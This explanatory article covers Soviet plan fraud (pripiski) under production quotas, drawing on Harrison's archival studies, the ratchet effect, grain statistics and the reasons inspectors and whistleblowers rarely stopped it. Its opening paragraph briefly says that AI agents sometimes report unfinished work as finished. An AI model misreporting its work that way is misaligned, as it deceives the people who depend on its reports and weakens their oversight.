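# Falsified output reports under production quotas

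## Why a production quota can reward the report instead of the output

A production quota, or plan target, is the amount that a factory, farm or region must produce or deliver in a set period. A quota can reward the report instead of the output when the people rewarded for meeting it also supply the figures that show whether they did. These self-reported figures often overstated real output in the planned economies of the twentieth century. The practice has a long record in the Soviet Union, and it also appeared in China's grain figures in 1958, in Uzbek cotton in the 1970s and 1980s and, in another form, in Chinese growth statistics since the 1990s. AI agents (AI models that carry out a task through many actions with tools) sometimes report unfinished work as finished, though the similarity may or may not be superficial.

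A Soviet factory director in the 1940s might have two days left in the month and output of 97 against a plan of 100. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who interviewed Soviet emigrants for a book published in 1957, found that missing the monthly plan by one percentage point cost a director a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent. *Forging Success*, a study of Soviet court and party records by the economic historian Harrison (2010), builds on that finding. Deputies and section heads shared in the bonus, so missing the plan also hurt the people whose loyalty the director needed to run the factory. Repeated failure brought reprimands, reassignment and lasting damage to a career.

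A director earns the full bonus at 100 percent of the quota but none at 97 percent. A director who is at 97 percent can try to produce the last 3 percent or can falsely report 100 percent. Soviet factories were notorious for "storming", a rush of production at the end of each plan period. *Factory and Manager in an Era of Reform*, a later article on Berliner's work, lists storming alongside hoarding and the neglect of customers in favour of whatever was easy to make.

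Whether a false report works depends on who reads it. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set the broad priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, and the ministries and local authorities divided the quotas among factories, farms and offices. Reports of fulfilment went back up the same chain to the centre, meaning the top leadership and its planners. At every level, officials' reputations depended on the ratio of reported performance to plan. A regional party secretary looked like an effective organiser if all the region's factories reported 100 percent of plan, but had a failure to explain after exposing a false report. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006) treats this as the general problem of hierarchy, because superiors monitor their subordinates largely with information that the subordinates provide.

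### What pripiski were, and what they were not

Pripiski, from the Russian verb *pripisyvat'* ("to add on"), are the fictional output that a manager writes into a report so that the plan appears fulfilled. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives a simple case. The plan requires 100 tons of steel, and the enterprise reports 100 but delivers 70. The other 30 tons are pripiski. The state purchaser is now 30 tons short, and so are the steel users further down the line, who have their own quotas to meet. State plans had the force of law, so the false report was a crime, and anyone could have detected it by weighing the steel.

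Managers hid materials, equipment and even workers as insurance against late deliveries or a sudden rise in the quota. A manager who drew on these reserves in a bad month met the production quota with goods that existed, so the deception was about inputs rather than output. This could still be illegal, because a factory that left some of its machines or workers out of the count overstated its productivity, for which it also had a plan. Harrison likewise separates pure invention from borrowing, in which a factory counted next month's output in this month's report and meant to catch up. The borrowed goods were add-ons on the day of the report because they did not yet exist, but they left no permanent shortfall in the total if the factory caught up.

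Poor quality is harder to classify. A factory that made bad bricks from bad clay and declared them as such deceived nobody. But Harrison counts "quality shading" as a method of plan fraud, because the seller claimed to have met the quota with products made from inferior materials or to inferior standards. Unlike the missing 30 tons, these goods did change hands. Honest error involves no intent to deceive. Martha Lampland's research on Hungarian farm accounts of the 1950s, which Harrison cites, distinguishes provisional numbers, which everyone expects to correct later, from numbers that farmers had learned to distort to their own advantage. An early harvest estimate that turns out too high counts as provisional, provided that someone corrects it.

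Producers could also meet a quota without the intended output by inflating prices instead of inventing goods. Quotas for foodstuffs and timber were set by weight or volume, but industrial quotas were usually set in rubles, at plan prices that were supposed to stay fixed. A producer could modify a machine, claim an improvement, obtain a higher plan price and fill the ruble quota with less real production. Planners had to judge the improvement from the producer's own costs and arguments. Harrison and Kim compare official Soviet growth rates for 1951 to 1987 with CIA estimates designed to remove this hidden inflation. For machinery, the official rate was 11.2 percent a year and the CIA's was 5.6. For fuels, which offer far less scope for redesign, the official rate was 5.6 percent and the CIA's was 5.5. The CIA's figures are also estimates, but the pattern across industries is what one would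 expect if producers inflated prices most where planners had the most difficulty checking their claims.

### The ratchet effect and the modest lie

The false output claims in the Soviet archives are modest, even though bonuses grew when a factory exceeded its plan, which would seem to give a director who invented a figure reason to choose a high one. Among the cases that the party's disciplinary body investigated between 1943 and 1962, 16 give the level of fulfilment that the manager falsely claimed. Harrison found that the lowest claim was 100 percent and the median was 100.9 percent.

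His explanation is the ratchet effect, in which planners raise an enterprise's next target because it met or exceeded the last one. Soviet planners called their method "planning from the achieved level". According to Linz's *Ratchet Effect*, a factory that overfulfilled this year's plan received a higher one next year without a matching increase in materials, so a large bonus now made the next bonus less likely. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) formally models the same trade-off, with an enterprise weighing the reward for better performance today against the more ambitious targets that will follow. By claiming 100.9 percent, the director collected the bonus and gave planners little basis for raising the quota, whereas a claim of 115 percent would have led to a quota far above anything the factory had actually produced.

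The ratchet also pushed managers to underreport. Linz reports that in good periods they held output down, saved materials for later or traded them to other firms, and sometimes produced extra goods that they left out of the report. A run of reports close to 100 percent of plan could therefore hide both bad months and good ones. During the reforms of the late 1980s, policy makers lengthened the plan period to five years to ease the pressure, but this did not help much because the bonus still depended mainly on the annual targets.

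Economists have argued over how strong the ratchet was. David Granick concluded in 1980, from a statistical study, that Soviet planners did not raise targets in response to good performance. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* disputes this, citing East German data and a rereading of the Soviet sources Granick relied on. In the East German data, planners adjusted targets after the fact, partly in response to performance. Keren, Miller and Thornton argue on theoretical grounds in *The Ratchet* that under the standard Soviet bonus scheme the ratchet usually, but not always, keeps an enterprise from producing at capacity.

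Managers' expectation of a ratchet, in which higher reported output raises the next quota, may be enough to explain why false claims clustered just above the quota. This explanation fits the figures well, but there are only 16 cases, and other motives could produce the same pattern. Managers had no reason to forge a report of 98 percent, since it earned no bonus, and a claim just over the quota probably drew less attention than a record would have. We therefore can't rule out that managers were simply avoiding attention.

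### How much to produce and how much to invent

In Harrison's model, the manager has to report the plan target, and can reach it with real output, x, false output, f, or some of each, so long as x + f equals the target. Real output takes labour, materials and equipment. False output takes effort and uses up favours, because a buyer who has received 70 tons must be willing to sign for 100, and colleagues must keep quiet. *Forging Success* (Harrison 2009), an earlier draft of the same study, assumes that each further unit of either kind costs more than the one before. Total cost is then lowest when the next real unit and the next false unit cost the same.

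Suppose, in an invented example that uses no Soviet data, that a manager has a target of 100 units. Producing x units costs x²/200, and falsely reporting f units costs f²/20. An honest manager produces all 100 units at a cost of 50. The hundredth unit adds almost 1 to that cost, while a first false unit would cost only 0.05, so the manager saves by replacing one with the other. Each further replacement saves less, until one more real unit costs the same as one more false unit. Those costs are about x/100 and f/10, so they are equal when x is ten times f. Since x and f must add up to 100, the total cost is lowest near x = 90.9 and f = 9.1, where it is 45.5.

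| Invented case | Real output x | False output f | Lowest total cost | Cost if honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of 100 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 45.5 | 50 |
| Target of 120 | 109.1 | 10.9 | 65.5 | 72 |
| Target of 100, deception twice as costly | 95.2 | 4.8 | 47.6 | 50 |
| Target of 100, production twice as costly | 83.3 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 100 |

A higher target raises both production and false reporting. In the example, the centre demands 20 more units and the factory actually produces 18.2 of them, which partly explains why a leadership that knew about false reports might still prefer high targets. The false share stays at one eleventh only because of the cost formulas used here. If the factory were close to its capacity, production costs would rise more steeply and a larger share of the reported increase would be false.

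Doubling the cost of deception, through heavier penalties or better rewards for informers, cuts false output, f, to about 4.8 and raises real output. A supply failure that doubles the cost of production lowers real output to 83.3 and raises false output to 16.7. Harrison mentions farmers whose harvest went wrong late in the season and who could often meet the plan only by lying. The director with two days left is in much the same position and can hardly change real output from 97. Reporting three false units would cost 0.45 on the example's scale and would bring a bonus of several months' accumulated goodwill, or half a salary.

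In three of the four cases the centre receives the same report, 100, although real output ranges from 83.3 to 95.2, so the record does not show the bad supply year. Harrison and Kim face this problem when measuring how demanding Soviet plans were. They cannot use reported plan failures, because a more demanding plan normally led to more cheating, which concealed the shortfalls. They rely instead on what planners said they believed and intended.

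Harrison's conclusion that all managers lie to some extent, and that complete honesty is never their best choice, depends on his assumption that the first small lie costs next to nothing. If any lie instead carried a fixed cost, such as fear of prison or dislike of lying, the manager in the first case of the example would stay honest once that cost exceeded about 4.5, the amount the lie saves. Harrison's assumption has some support from experiments he cites by Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely, in which most people were comfortable altering the truth a little to their own advantage but balked at major fabrication. Small additions would therefore come easily to most managers, though hardly to all. The model also treats each manager as deciding alone, and it does not explain why Soviet plan fraud came in waves.

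### A comparison with company executives

If bonuses for reported results encourage false reports, they should do so outside the Soviet Union too. Harrison tests this with unpublished figures from a 2009 survey of 3,037 firms in 54 countries by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. He groups 2,614 of the firms by how much of their senior executives' pay depended on performance. Accounting fraud had occurred in the past year at 6.6 percent of the 499 firms where none of that pay depended on performance, 10.5 percent of the 1,805 where up to half did, and 15.5 percent of the 310 where more than half did.

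This is a correlation. PricewaterhouseCoopers' *The Global Economic Crime Survey* (2009) reports a similar contrast for fraud of every kind but treats it cautiously. Fraud had affected 36 percent of firms in the group with the most variable pay and 20 percent of those with no variable pay. Size could account for part of the difference. Among organisations with more than 1,000 employees, 46 percent reported some economic crime, against 15 percent of those with up to 200, and large companies may also be the ones that pay big bonuses. Firms that look harder also find more fraud. Of those that assessed their fraud risk every month, 51 percent reported fraud, against 26 percent of those that never assessed it.

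The survey is also difficult to use as evidence about false reporting. PricewaterhouseCoopers' category of accounting fraud includes fraudulent borrowing and unauthorised trading as well as manipulated accounts. Theft of company assets was also most common where executives had the most variable pay, even though theft does not depend on a performance target.

Harrison takes the figures to mean that Soviet incentives put most managers at elevated risk of committing fraud. By share of pay alone, the typical Soviet director would fall in the survey's middle group, where 10.5 percent of firms had fraud, rather than the highest. A bonus of 20 to 50 percent of basic salary is between a sixth and a third of total earnings. But the survey figures do not separate bonuses that grow steadily with results from bonuses that disappear below a threshold, as the director's did at 99 percent of the quota.

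## How Soviet managers falsified plan reports, 1930s to 1962

Party investigators were already using the word pripiski in the 1930s. Harrison cites two files of the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by Communist Party members. The 1934 file concerns a fishing trust in the Urals-Caspian region, and the 1937 file concerns false analyses of pig iron at the Novotula metallurgical factory. The command economy was then less than ten years old, so managers seem to have quickly learned to falsify reports. But nobody has studied the plan fraud of the 1930s systematically, and a few files can't show whether it was more or less common than after the war.

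### Counting grain before the harvest

The state itself overstated grain output. From 1933, Soviet statisticians calculated the official harvest from the biological yield, which is the weight of ripe grain standing in the field before the harvest. They subtracted too little for losses in cutting, carting and threshing, so the official figure exceeded the barn yield, the grain the farm had left afterward. According to Tauger's *The 1932 Harvest and the Famine of 1933*, they could deduct up to 10 percent, while real losses averaged at least 25 percent. For every 100 tons in the field, they therefore reported at least 90, although on average no more than 75 reached the barn.

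A decree of December 1932 set up commissions to measure the standing crop. Their staff laid wooden frames, one metre square, on the field at regular intervals, then cut, dried, husked and weighed the ears inside. In *Measuring Russian and Soviet Agricultural production in the 19th and 20th centuries*, Wheatcroft (2010) regards the frames as a genuine attempt at objectivity that came at the worst possible time. The famine of 1932–33 was beginning, and officials turned to concealment, treating the biological yield as if it were the barn yield. In July 1933 Stalin and his prime minister, Molotov, added to the pressure by declaring statisticians guilty of "wrecking", the Soviet term for sabotage.

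The frames probably mattered less than historians once thought. In West Siberia in 1933 they covered only two kinds of grain and about 5 percent of collective farms, according to Il’inykh (2022), *Организация урожайной статистики зерновых культур в Сибири в 1930-е годы*, a study of Siberian harvest statistics. Officials judged most fields by eye, and each office then corrected the figure it received from the level below. The table gives the region's grain yield in centners (100 kilograms) per hectare.

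| Source of the 1933 figure | Centners per hectare |
|---|---|
| Collective farms, mid-August | 7.5 |
| Machine and tractor stations and village councils | 8.3 |
| District land offices | 9.1 |
| State harvest commission in the region | 9.9 |
| Central harvest commission in Moscow | 9.8 |
| Final official figure | 9.4 |
| Threshing results | 7.7 |

Bad weather in late summer then damaged the crop. Robert Eikhe, the regional party secretary, asked Moscow to lower the figure to 9.3 and admitted that his own agricultural specialists thought even this was too high. Moscow settled on 9.4, which was 22 percent above the threshing results. Il'inykh describes the exchange as political bargaining in which neither side was trying to establish the real harvest.

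Farms, unlike factory directors, had a motive to understate their output. Moscow used the estimate of the standing crop to plan procurement, the compulsory delivery of farm produce to the state at state prices, so a farm that admitted to a good crop had to hand over more of it. District officials knew this and added a correction for the grain they assumed the farms were hiding. Some correction was probably justified, since the farms' forecast of 7.5, made before the bad weather, was still lower than the threshed 7.7. The threshing figures also came from farms, which may have hidden some grain at that stage too. Even so, the corrections were far larger than any concealment visible in these figures. Officials had no fixed method for calculating them, and an official who passed on the farms' figure unchanged risked being accused of siding with the peasants. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Soviet Statistics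 under Stalinism*, similarly concludes that, for Soviet grain statistics in general, the basic data in the archives are reliable and the distortion arose when officials reworked them.

The leadership later widened the gap between the official harvest and the grain actually stored in barns. In December 1935 the Politburo condemned the deduction for unavoidable losses as an arbitrary understatement of the harvest. From 1939 the official harvest included all losses, even grain that had rotted or fallen to the ground. In December 1942 the leadership forbade officials to collect threshing figures from collective farms, on the grounds that these distorted the true yield.

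Outsiders noticed the problem early. The official crop for 1933 was 89.8 million tons, the largest in Russia's history according to *RUSSIA’S HARVEST*, a newspaper report of the time. The Evening Star's *RUSSIA’S HARVEST IN 1933* (1934) objected that a record crop made no sense in a country still rationing bread. Wheatcroft (1981) recalls that the leading Western specialists on Soviet farming also refused to believe the growth in these figures. But in 1952 Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's closest deputies, still announced a harvest of 130 million tons and, in a speech quoted by the Marxist writer Tony Cliff, declared the grain problem "solved definitely and finally".

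### Trials and party investigations

The evidence for factories and farms improves from 1943, because Harrison found two sets of archival records. In July 1946 the government issued a secret decree ordering prosecutors to stop tolerating plan fraud, and courts held 160 trials over the next year. The justice ministries of the Soviet republics summarised 59 of these trials for Moscow. The smaller republics described about three quarters of their trials, but Russia described only a quarter of the 121 it listed, perhaps choosing the most serious.

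The other set consists of party investigations. Most managers belonged to the party, which had to expel them before a court could try them. In the late 1950s the party control commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year about all kinds of abuse and investigated about 1,000. Harrison found 101 investigations of plan fraud from 1943 to 1962, and investigators considered the fraud proven in 88 of them. He doesn't know how many complaints of plan fraud reached Moscow or how the commission chose among them. A 1961 report by the commission also mentions a few cases that are missing from its files.

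The two sets differ in geography. The fifth of the population living closest to Moscow accounts for half of the party investigations but less than a tenth of the trials. The fifth living furthest away accounts for 7 percent of the investigations but more than a third of the trials. Either set alone would give a very misleading picture of where Soviet plan fraud occurred.

The records also do not show how common plan fraud was or how large a typical fraud was. The average fraud was 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party investigations, but only 10 trials and 29 investigations give a percentage. If investigators preferred serious cases, these averages are too high for Soviet fraud as a whole. The percentages also refer to plans covering different periods. A shortfall of 22 percent in one month is less than 2 percent of a year's plan if the factory meets its quota in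 the other eleven months.

The average loss to the state was about 125,000 rubles in the trials and 1.7 million in the party investigations. A few huge cases raise both averages, and the medians were 20,000 and 329,000. For comparison, an average state employee earned about 570 rubles a month in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961. Harrison has posted the coded cases on a web page called *Soviet Plan Fraud* so others can test his results.

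### Four ways to fill a plan

Harrison sorts the party investigations by how the manager covered the shortfall and who could then expose the fraud. He adapted the idea from the economist Hyman Minsky, who classified borrowers by how they expected to repay their debts.

| Class of fraud | Cases | Share in agriculture | Average fraud as a share of a year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | 5 | 20% | 3% (1 case) |
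| Output borrowed from the next period | 21 | 0% | 7% (12 cases) |
| Simple fraud | 15 | 20% | 17% (4 cases) |
| Joint schemes of buyer and seller | 23 | 96% | 18% (9 cases) |
| Unclassified | 31 | 19% | 8% (4 cases) |

The cases add up to more than 88 because some managers used several methods. The last column is based on very few cases, so the ranking by size is only suggestive. The difference between town and country is much clearer. Nearly all the joint schemes took place on farms, and none of the borrowing did.

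**Hidden reserves.** In 1958 party investigators found that a cotton farm in Uzbekistan had undeclared land, and cotton grown there raised the farm's reported yield per hectare. No buyer was left short, so only people on the farm could reveal the deception. This may be why Harrison has only five cases of hidden reserves. In all five, the manager was involved in other abuses, such as corruption or favouring relatives, and an insider complained about those abuses.

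Managers could report a plan as fulfilled on time by counting output they finished the following month. On 31 August 1943, tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk, a centre of war production in the Urals, reported that it had fulfilled its August plan. It finished the August tanks on 15 September, so at the end of September it still had 44 percent of that month's plan to produce. The regional party leadership found out but did not report the shortfall, and told the director to make it up by 5 October. On 2 October he reported that the factory had fulfilled 100.3 percent of its September plan. The factory reached that figure on 15 October, and it reported zero output for the first half of October.

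The factory completed the September plan exactly thirty days after the August plan, so by then it was producing at the required rate but two weeks behind. A factory that stays two weeks behind overstates its total output only once, in the month when it first borrows from the next month's production. After that, each month's false addition replaces the one before. The army still had to wait two weeks for its tanks, and someone on the buyer's side normally had to sign for goods that had not arrived. The scheme was discovered after the minister for the tank industry awarded the factory third prize in a national contest. Harrison's earlier draft adds that the director tried to hide the award from the workers, who knew they had not earned it. Their complaints probably exposed him.

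If a manager reported no output for two weeks and a full quota by the end of the month, the report would look just like storming, an end-of-month rush to meet the quota. Harrison asks in the draft whether managers sometimes invented this rush to hide borrowing. He doesn't answer the question, and monthly reports alone would not be enough to answer it.

In **simple fraud**, the manager had no plan to make up the shortfall and hoped to avoid notice or to have moved on before anyone complained. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised to end the urban housing shortage within 10 to 12 years. In the last days of December 1960, the leaders of Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished, although they lacked floors, plaster, water, drains and heating, and some had no roof. Four of the city's six new kindergartens were closed or never opened. The city had done much the same in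 the two previous years, and had spent 16 million rubles repairing its new housing from 1958 and 11 million on that from 1959.

The same city leaders who certified the buildings took credit for completing them. In 1959 the city administration illegally cut its own construction plan, failed to complete even the smaller plan, and paid out a million rubles in bonuses for fulfilling it. The future residents would have refused the buildings, but certification did not require their signatures. The provincial party defended the officials responsible, although the residents' protests reached the press. Other simple frauds involved no goods, as when one transport depot invented journeys for its drivers.

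**Joint schemes.** A seller could also collude with the buyer so that both appeared to fulfill their plans. In 1960 the rural provinces of western Ukraine had to send 607,000 tons of potatoes to the industrial east, and on 1 November they were 147,000 tons short. The Ukrainian government decided to accept storage certificates instead, which meant that a farm had officially sold its potatoes but would keep them until spring.

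The leaders of Ovruch, a district in Zhitomir province, gave their farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms had not yet delivered. The state procurement office paid the farms 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles in total. Any farm that failed to deliver would have to buy its potatoes back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. By spring the potatoes were gone, and the farms paid 1.4 million rubles. They lost 720,000 rubles, which the procurement office gained.

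On paper, the office had fulfilled the plan by buying 2,000 tons of potatoes from the farms and reselling them at the planned profit. But the "customers" were the farms themselves, and the workers of eastern Ukraine got nothing. The loss showed in the farms' accounts, which deteriorated, and the farms had less cash to pay their members. Some of the potatoes may well have existed in November, since the farms are supposed to have eaten them over the winter. Harrison thinks both sides in schemes like this often expected the default from the start. The penalty clause gave the buyer a full retail profit, so the buyer certainly lost no money when the farms defaulted.

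In other joint schemes the goods existed but the state counted them twice. Krasnyi Kholm, a district north of Moscow, had to supply 38.4 tons of dairy products in 1958 and was falling short in December. Local officials told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send people to buy dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The buyers came back with a ton and a half, about 4 percent of the plan, and the farms sold it to the state.

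If a farm bought a ton of butter in the shops and delivered it to the state, the state counted that butter twice, because another farm had already delivered it. Retail statistics also recorded the ton as sold to consumers, who had in fact found less butter in the shops. The farms lost money on every kilogram because they paid the retail price and received the lower procurement price. Their managers accepted the loss because the deliveries let them fulfill the plan.

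In 1960, two Leningrad breweries inflated their reported output by selling malt to each other. Red Bavaria bought 1.7 million rubles' worth from Stepan Razin and then sold about the same amount back. Each brewery counted its sale as output, along with unfinished malt. Together these added only one or two percent of each brewery's quarterly plan, but that was enough to lift both just over 100 percent.

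### Were large frauds rare?

Before the archives opened, most of what Western researchers knew came from Soviet emigrants, who gave fairly consistent accounts. Berliner's interviewees in the 1950s said that managers often "prolonged the day" by counting output from the next period, but rarely dared to invent a figure. In 1986 Stephen Shenfield and Philip Hanson, who had interviewed former Soviet statisticians, concluded that pripiski (false additions to reported output) were widespread but not usually large. A former ministry official told them that no serious person falsified reports, because everyone was checking all the time.

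In the party investigations Harrison studied, the median fraud was 16 percent of the plan, and one in ten was about half the plan or more. The frauds lasted seven or eight months on average, which suggests that checking was not both constant and effective. The false reports usually claimed just over 100 percent of the plan. If a manager reported 101 percent when the factory had produced only 80, the fraud was large, but a colleague who saw only the report could easily take it for a small adjustment.

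The emigrants may still have been right that small frauds were far more common. Investigators had little reason to write up a one percent exaggeration, so the lack of such cases in the files doesn't show that they were rare. Harrison tries to estimate how many are missing using Daniele Fanelli's review of scientific misconduct, in which 2 percent of scientists admitted to fabricating data and 34 percent to lesser offences, a ratio of 1 to 17. If Soviet managers had the same ratio, only one in twenty recorded frauds was minor, and a third of all major frauds reached the files, then about one in a thousand minor frauds was recorded. All three numbers are assumptions, and scientists answering a survey are not much like Soviet managers under a quota. Still, the calculation shows that there could easily have been a very large number of small frauds even though the files contain mostly large ones.

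The files are evidence against the belief that large frauds were rare *because* the authorities soon exposed them. The emigrants were also poorly placed to judge this, because the Soviet Union mostly let only junior staff leave. Junior staff would seldom have been present when a district party secretary told a dozen farm managers to buy butter.

### Nove's law and the waves of fraud

The economist Alec Nove accepted in 1956 that false reports inflated the level of Soviet output, but argued that they did not inflate its growth, because he saw no reason why managers should cheat more in one year than in another. If every annual figure is 10 percent too high, the growth rate calculated from them is still correct. This "law of equal cheating" was convenient for people working with Soviet statistics, but Gregory Grossman complained in 1960 that it sat on an "unmerited throne". Grossman and Shenfield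 both suspected that managers cheated more when plans were more ambitious.

In a hypothetical example that assumes they were right, real output grows by 5 percent a year, and the false addition rises from 5 to 10 percent of real output and then falls back.

| Year | Real output | False addition | Reported output | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 5% | 105.0 | – |
| 2 | 105.0 | 10% | 115.5 | 10.0% |
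| 3 | 110.3 | 5% | 115.8 | 0.2% |

Reported growth is correct for the two years combined, at just over 10 percent, but far too high for the first year and far too low for the second.

The party investigations suggest that cheating rose and fell. Counted by year of offence, cases peaked during the war, in 1952 and in 1960, with the sharpest peak in 1960, and fell to almost nothing after each peak. The methods also changed. Nearly all the wartime cases involved borrowed output. Hidden reserves, simple fraud and the first joint schemes appeared in Stalin's last years, and by the late 1950s joint schemes had replaced the other methods.

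In the published version of his paper, Harrison attributed increases in the number of cases to real crime waves, though in his 2009 draft he had thought that more policing was probably part of the explanation. When police crack down, they usually start to pursue pettier offences, so the average case should get smaller as the number of cases grows. Harrison found instead that each additional case in a year went with an increase of more than 10 percent in the value of the frauds. In 1961 the control commission apologised for having neglected warnings about false reports in agriculture, which is further evidence against a crackdown.

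This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. The calculation uses only 59 observations, and a fraud that lasted two years counts as two of them. Joint schemes were large and came mostly in the last wave, so the result may depend heavily on 1960. The Riazan meat scandal, which broke in January 1961, could also have prompted people to report frauds from the year before. That would produce a peak in the 1960 data even if fraud was no more common that year than usual.

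If the waves were real, something must have made many managers cheat at the same time. Harrison's explanation is that they copied one another. Managers could not know how dangerous a false report was, so they watched what happened to others. A farm chairman who saw neighbours fill their quotas with storage certificates and go unpunished would conclude that the risk was small, and the next farm would then learn from his example. The Soviet economy was also growing more steadily in the 1950s than at any time since the command system began, which made good reports believable and left fewer bad years to expose false ones. This steady growth makes failed supplies a weaker explanation, although a manager who weighs the difficulty of producing against the risk of lying will lie more when production gets harder.

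Copying would also explain why some schemes grew too large to hide. In Zubova Poliana, a district of Mordovia, investigators counted 76 people, 39 of them farm managers, who knew about a 1960 fraud involving almost a million eggs. The practice became more dangerous as it spread, though it may have felt safer to each person who joined. A district can buy its missing butter from its neighbours, but this stops working when they are trying to do the same.

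None of this shows that one manager learned from another, and a common order from above could produce the same pattern. Investigators found schemes like the one in Ovruch all over Zhitomir province, but the Ukrainian government had authorised storage certificates for the whole republic. Ambitious targets may also have caused the fraud. Khrushchev's promises on housing and meat put the same pressure on many regions at once, and Harrison's 2016 article says that Shenfield, who had linked fraud to ambitious plans, was "on the right track". Imitation and ambitious targets could together explain the late 1950s, since the targets would give managers a reason to cheat and other people's success would show them how. The wave of 1952 is harder to explain by either.

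Harrison thinks that pripiski probably did little to distort the figures for economic growth over decades, but that those for particular years may be wrong by unknown amounts. Managers soon had to produce the output they had reported early, and when investigators caught a large fraud, they were supposed to take it out of the figures. His view of growth is therefore closer to Nove's than the waves might suggest.

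Grain figures need separate treatment because Nove's law was about managers and their accountants and did not allow for statisticians who changed what they were measuring. The official harvest rose from 69.9 million tons in 1932 to 89.8 million in 1933, when statisticians switched to the biological yield. Some of that increase was probably real, since 1932 was a very poor year. In the mid-1950s Soviet statisticians recalculated the harvests in barn yields, but only back to 1933. Wheatcroft points out that they left the distorted figures for 1926 to 1932 unchanged.

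## Why Soviet inspectors, courts and insiders rarely stopped it

A factory that reported 100 tons of steel but delivered 70 could not hide the shortfall from its buyer. Accountants, local officials and ordinary workers could often see it too. But the frauds recorded in the party's files lasted seven or eight months on average, so in a typical case somebody had probably known for months and kept quiet.

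### Buyers, accountants and statisticians

Buyers could most easily see that a delivery was false, and they had reason to complain because their own quotas depended on the goods. But a complaint did not produce the missing steel, and a buyer who signed for it earned the supplier's goodwill. Harrison points out that buyers could stop tolerating false deliveries if planners suddenly raised their quotas. The joint schemes on farms removed even that risk, because the false sale also filled the buyer's plan. In 1960 officials in Kalinin province counted nearly 20 tons of inedible meat toward their planned purchases. They hoped to cover themselves by selling much of it back to the farms that had supplied it. Shoppers in the towns, who went without the goods, never saw the reports.

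Accountants could see payments that made no sense, such as a farm buying butter in shops to sell to the state at a loss. But they worked under the manager whose figures they were checking, and their superiors could tell them to ignore such payments. When the farms of Krasnyi Kholm bought their butter, the local agricultural inspectorate advised farm accountants not to obstruct the cash payments. Banks should also have been an obstacle, because Soviet enterprises were supposed to pay each other by traceable transfer, but enterprises could withdraw large sums in cash when they needed to. Nearly all the former Soviet employees whom the economist Susan Linz interviewed said they knew about falsified reports, except for the accountants. Accountants are unlikely to have known less than everyone else, and may have been less willing to admit it.

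Statisticians in Moscow worked from the reports. A wave of false farm sales did show up in other figures, as farms lost money and retail sales looked healthy while households had cash they could not spend. These figures indicated a problem somewhere but did not identify the farms responsible. Statisticians knew about the practice in general. One told an interviewer in 1989 that pripiski were "a system" that had survived decades of monitoring, and that the authorities mostly punished small enterprises. The leadership's attack on statisticians as "wreckers" in 1933 had also shown the danger of reporting unwelcome figures.

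### Regional leaders

A regional party secretary had authority over the seller, the buyer and the local inspectors, and so could have compared their accounts. But the secretary's reputation also depended on their reports. In Cheliabinsk, for example, party leaders helped a tank factory hide its late output. Local party or government officials made up 85 of the 454 people accused in the proven party investigations, but only 9 of the 163 defendants at the trials of 1946 and 1947. Harrison concludes that prosecutors rarely charged important people. These figures probably overstate the difference, because the party files include the big farm schemes of the late 1950s, which local officials often organised.

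A superior who knew about a false report also gained power over the manager who wrote it, because the knowledge was compromising evidence, or *kompromat*. In *Structures of Trust after Stalin*, Gorlizki (2013) argues that such evidence could make a regional leader trust subordinates more, because the leader could ruin them if they were disloyal. His main example is Mir Dzhafar Bagirov, who ran Azerbaijan under Stalin. Bagirov promoted allies with politically dangerous pasts, including a former Turkish army officer, and in 1951 and 1952 his administration fabricated criminal cases against whistleblowers and journalists. Much of this account comes from a former security agent whom Bagirov had imprisoned, but a separate investigation by the party's Central Committee confirmed it.

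The secrets in Gorlizki's example concern people's political pasts, and nobody has shown that regional leaders collected false output reports for the same purpose. Such reports would have suited that purpose well, though, because plan fraud was a crime and most managers had broken some rule.

### The party control commission

According to Getty's *Pragmatists and Puritans*, the party reorganised its control commission in 1934 to investigate misconduct at every level, and on paper the commission's agents could give "obligatory instructions" to any party or state body. Its members' reputations did not depend on a local plan. But they were far away, relied heavily on letters from the public, and sent about nine in ten of those letters back to local authorities.

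Complaints sent to Moscow could end up with the people they accused. *Whistleblower or Troublemaker* (Harrison 2009) describes one such case, drawing on the commission's report. In 1956 and 1957, the party secretary of Denau, a district of Uzbekistan near the Afghan border, conspired with other local leaders and farm managers to leave more than 10,000 acres of cotton out of the records. This raised the reported yield per acre above the centre's target, and the state made them "heroes of socialist labour". Moscow received anonymous complaints and passed them to the provincial party committee, which passed them to the Denau committee. The Denau committee, whose secretary was one of the accused, filed them away.

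An investigator from Moscow uncovered the fraud in 1959, when he came to Denau to look into a pensioner's complaint about other matters.

### Insiders who complained

The pensioner, Nikolaenko, had been a farm storekeeper and wrote to newspapers about mismanagement on his collective farm. In March 1958 the farm chairman had Nikolaenko's vegetable plot and orchard ploughed up. The chairman, the district's KGB officer and a local party official then challenged him to a fistfight, and afterwards claimed that he had threatened to murder the deputy chairman. The police arrested him in May, and the district prosecutor charged him with planning to kill several local leaders.

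The plan failed once it involved people outside the district. The provincial court threw out the case twice. The prosecutor then sent Nikolaenko to a psychiatric clinic in Tashkent, the Uzbek capital, where doctors found no reason to hold him and released him in December. By then his daughter had lost her job, the family had lost his pension and the chairman had ordered their house demolished. The republic's chief prosecutor dismissed the district prosecutor in 1959. The only further penalty on record came after Moscow intervened, when one provincial party official was demoted and reprimanded.

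This is a single case, and Nikolaenko was unusually persistent. Lampert's *Whistleblowers, Managers and the State* uses a larger sample of 70 stories from the national press, mainly *Pravda*, between 1979 and 1983. The stories concern many kinds of abuse, including false reporting. Harrison gives Lampert's counts of the outcomes. Of the 80 people accused, 64 received some penalty, but for 31 of them it was a reprimand, and courts convicted only two. Of the 66 people who complained, 39 suffered retaliation. Managers dismissed 26 of them at some stage, and 14 of these got their jobs back and kept them.

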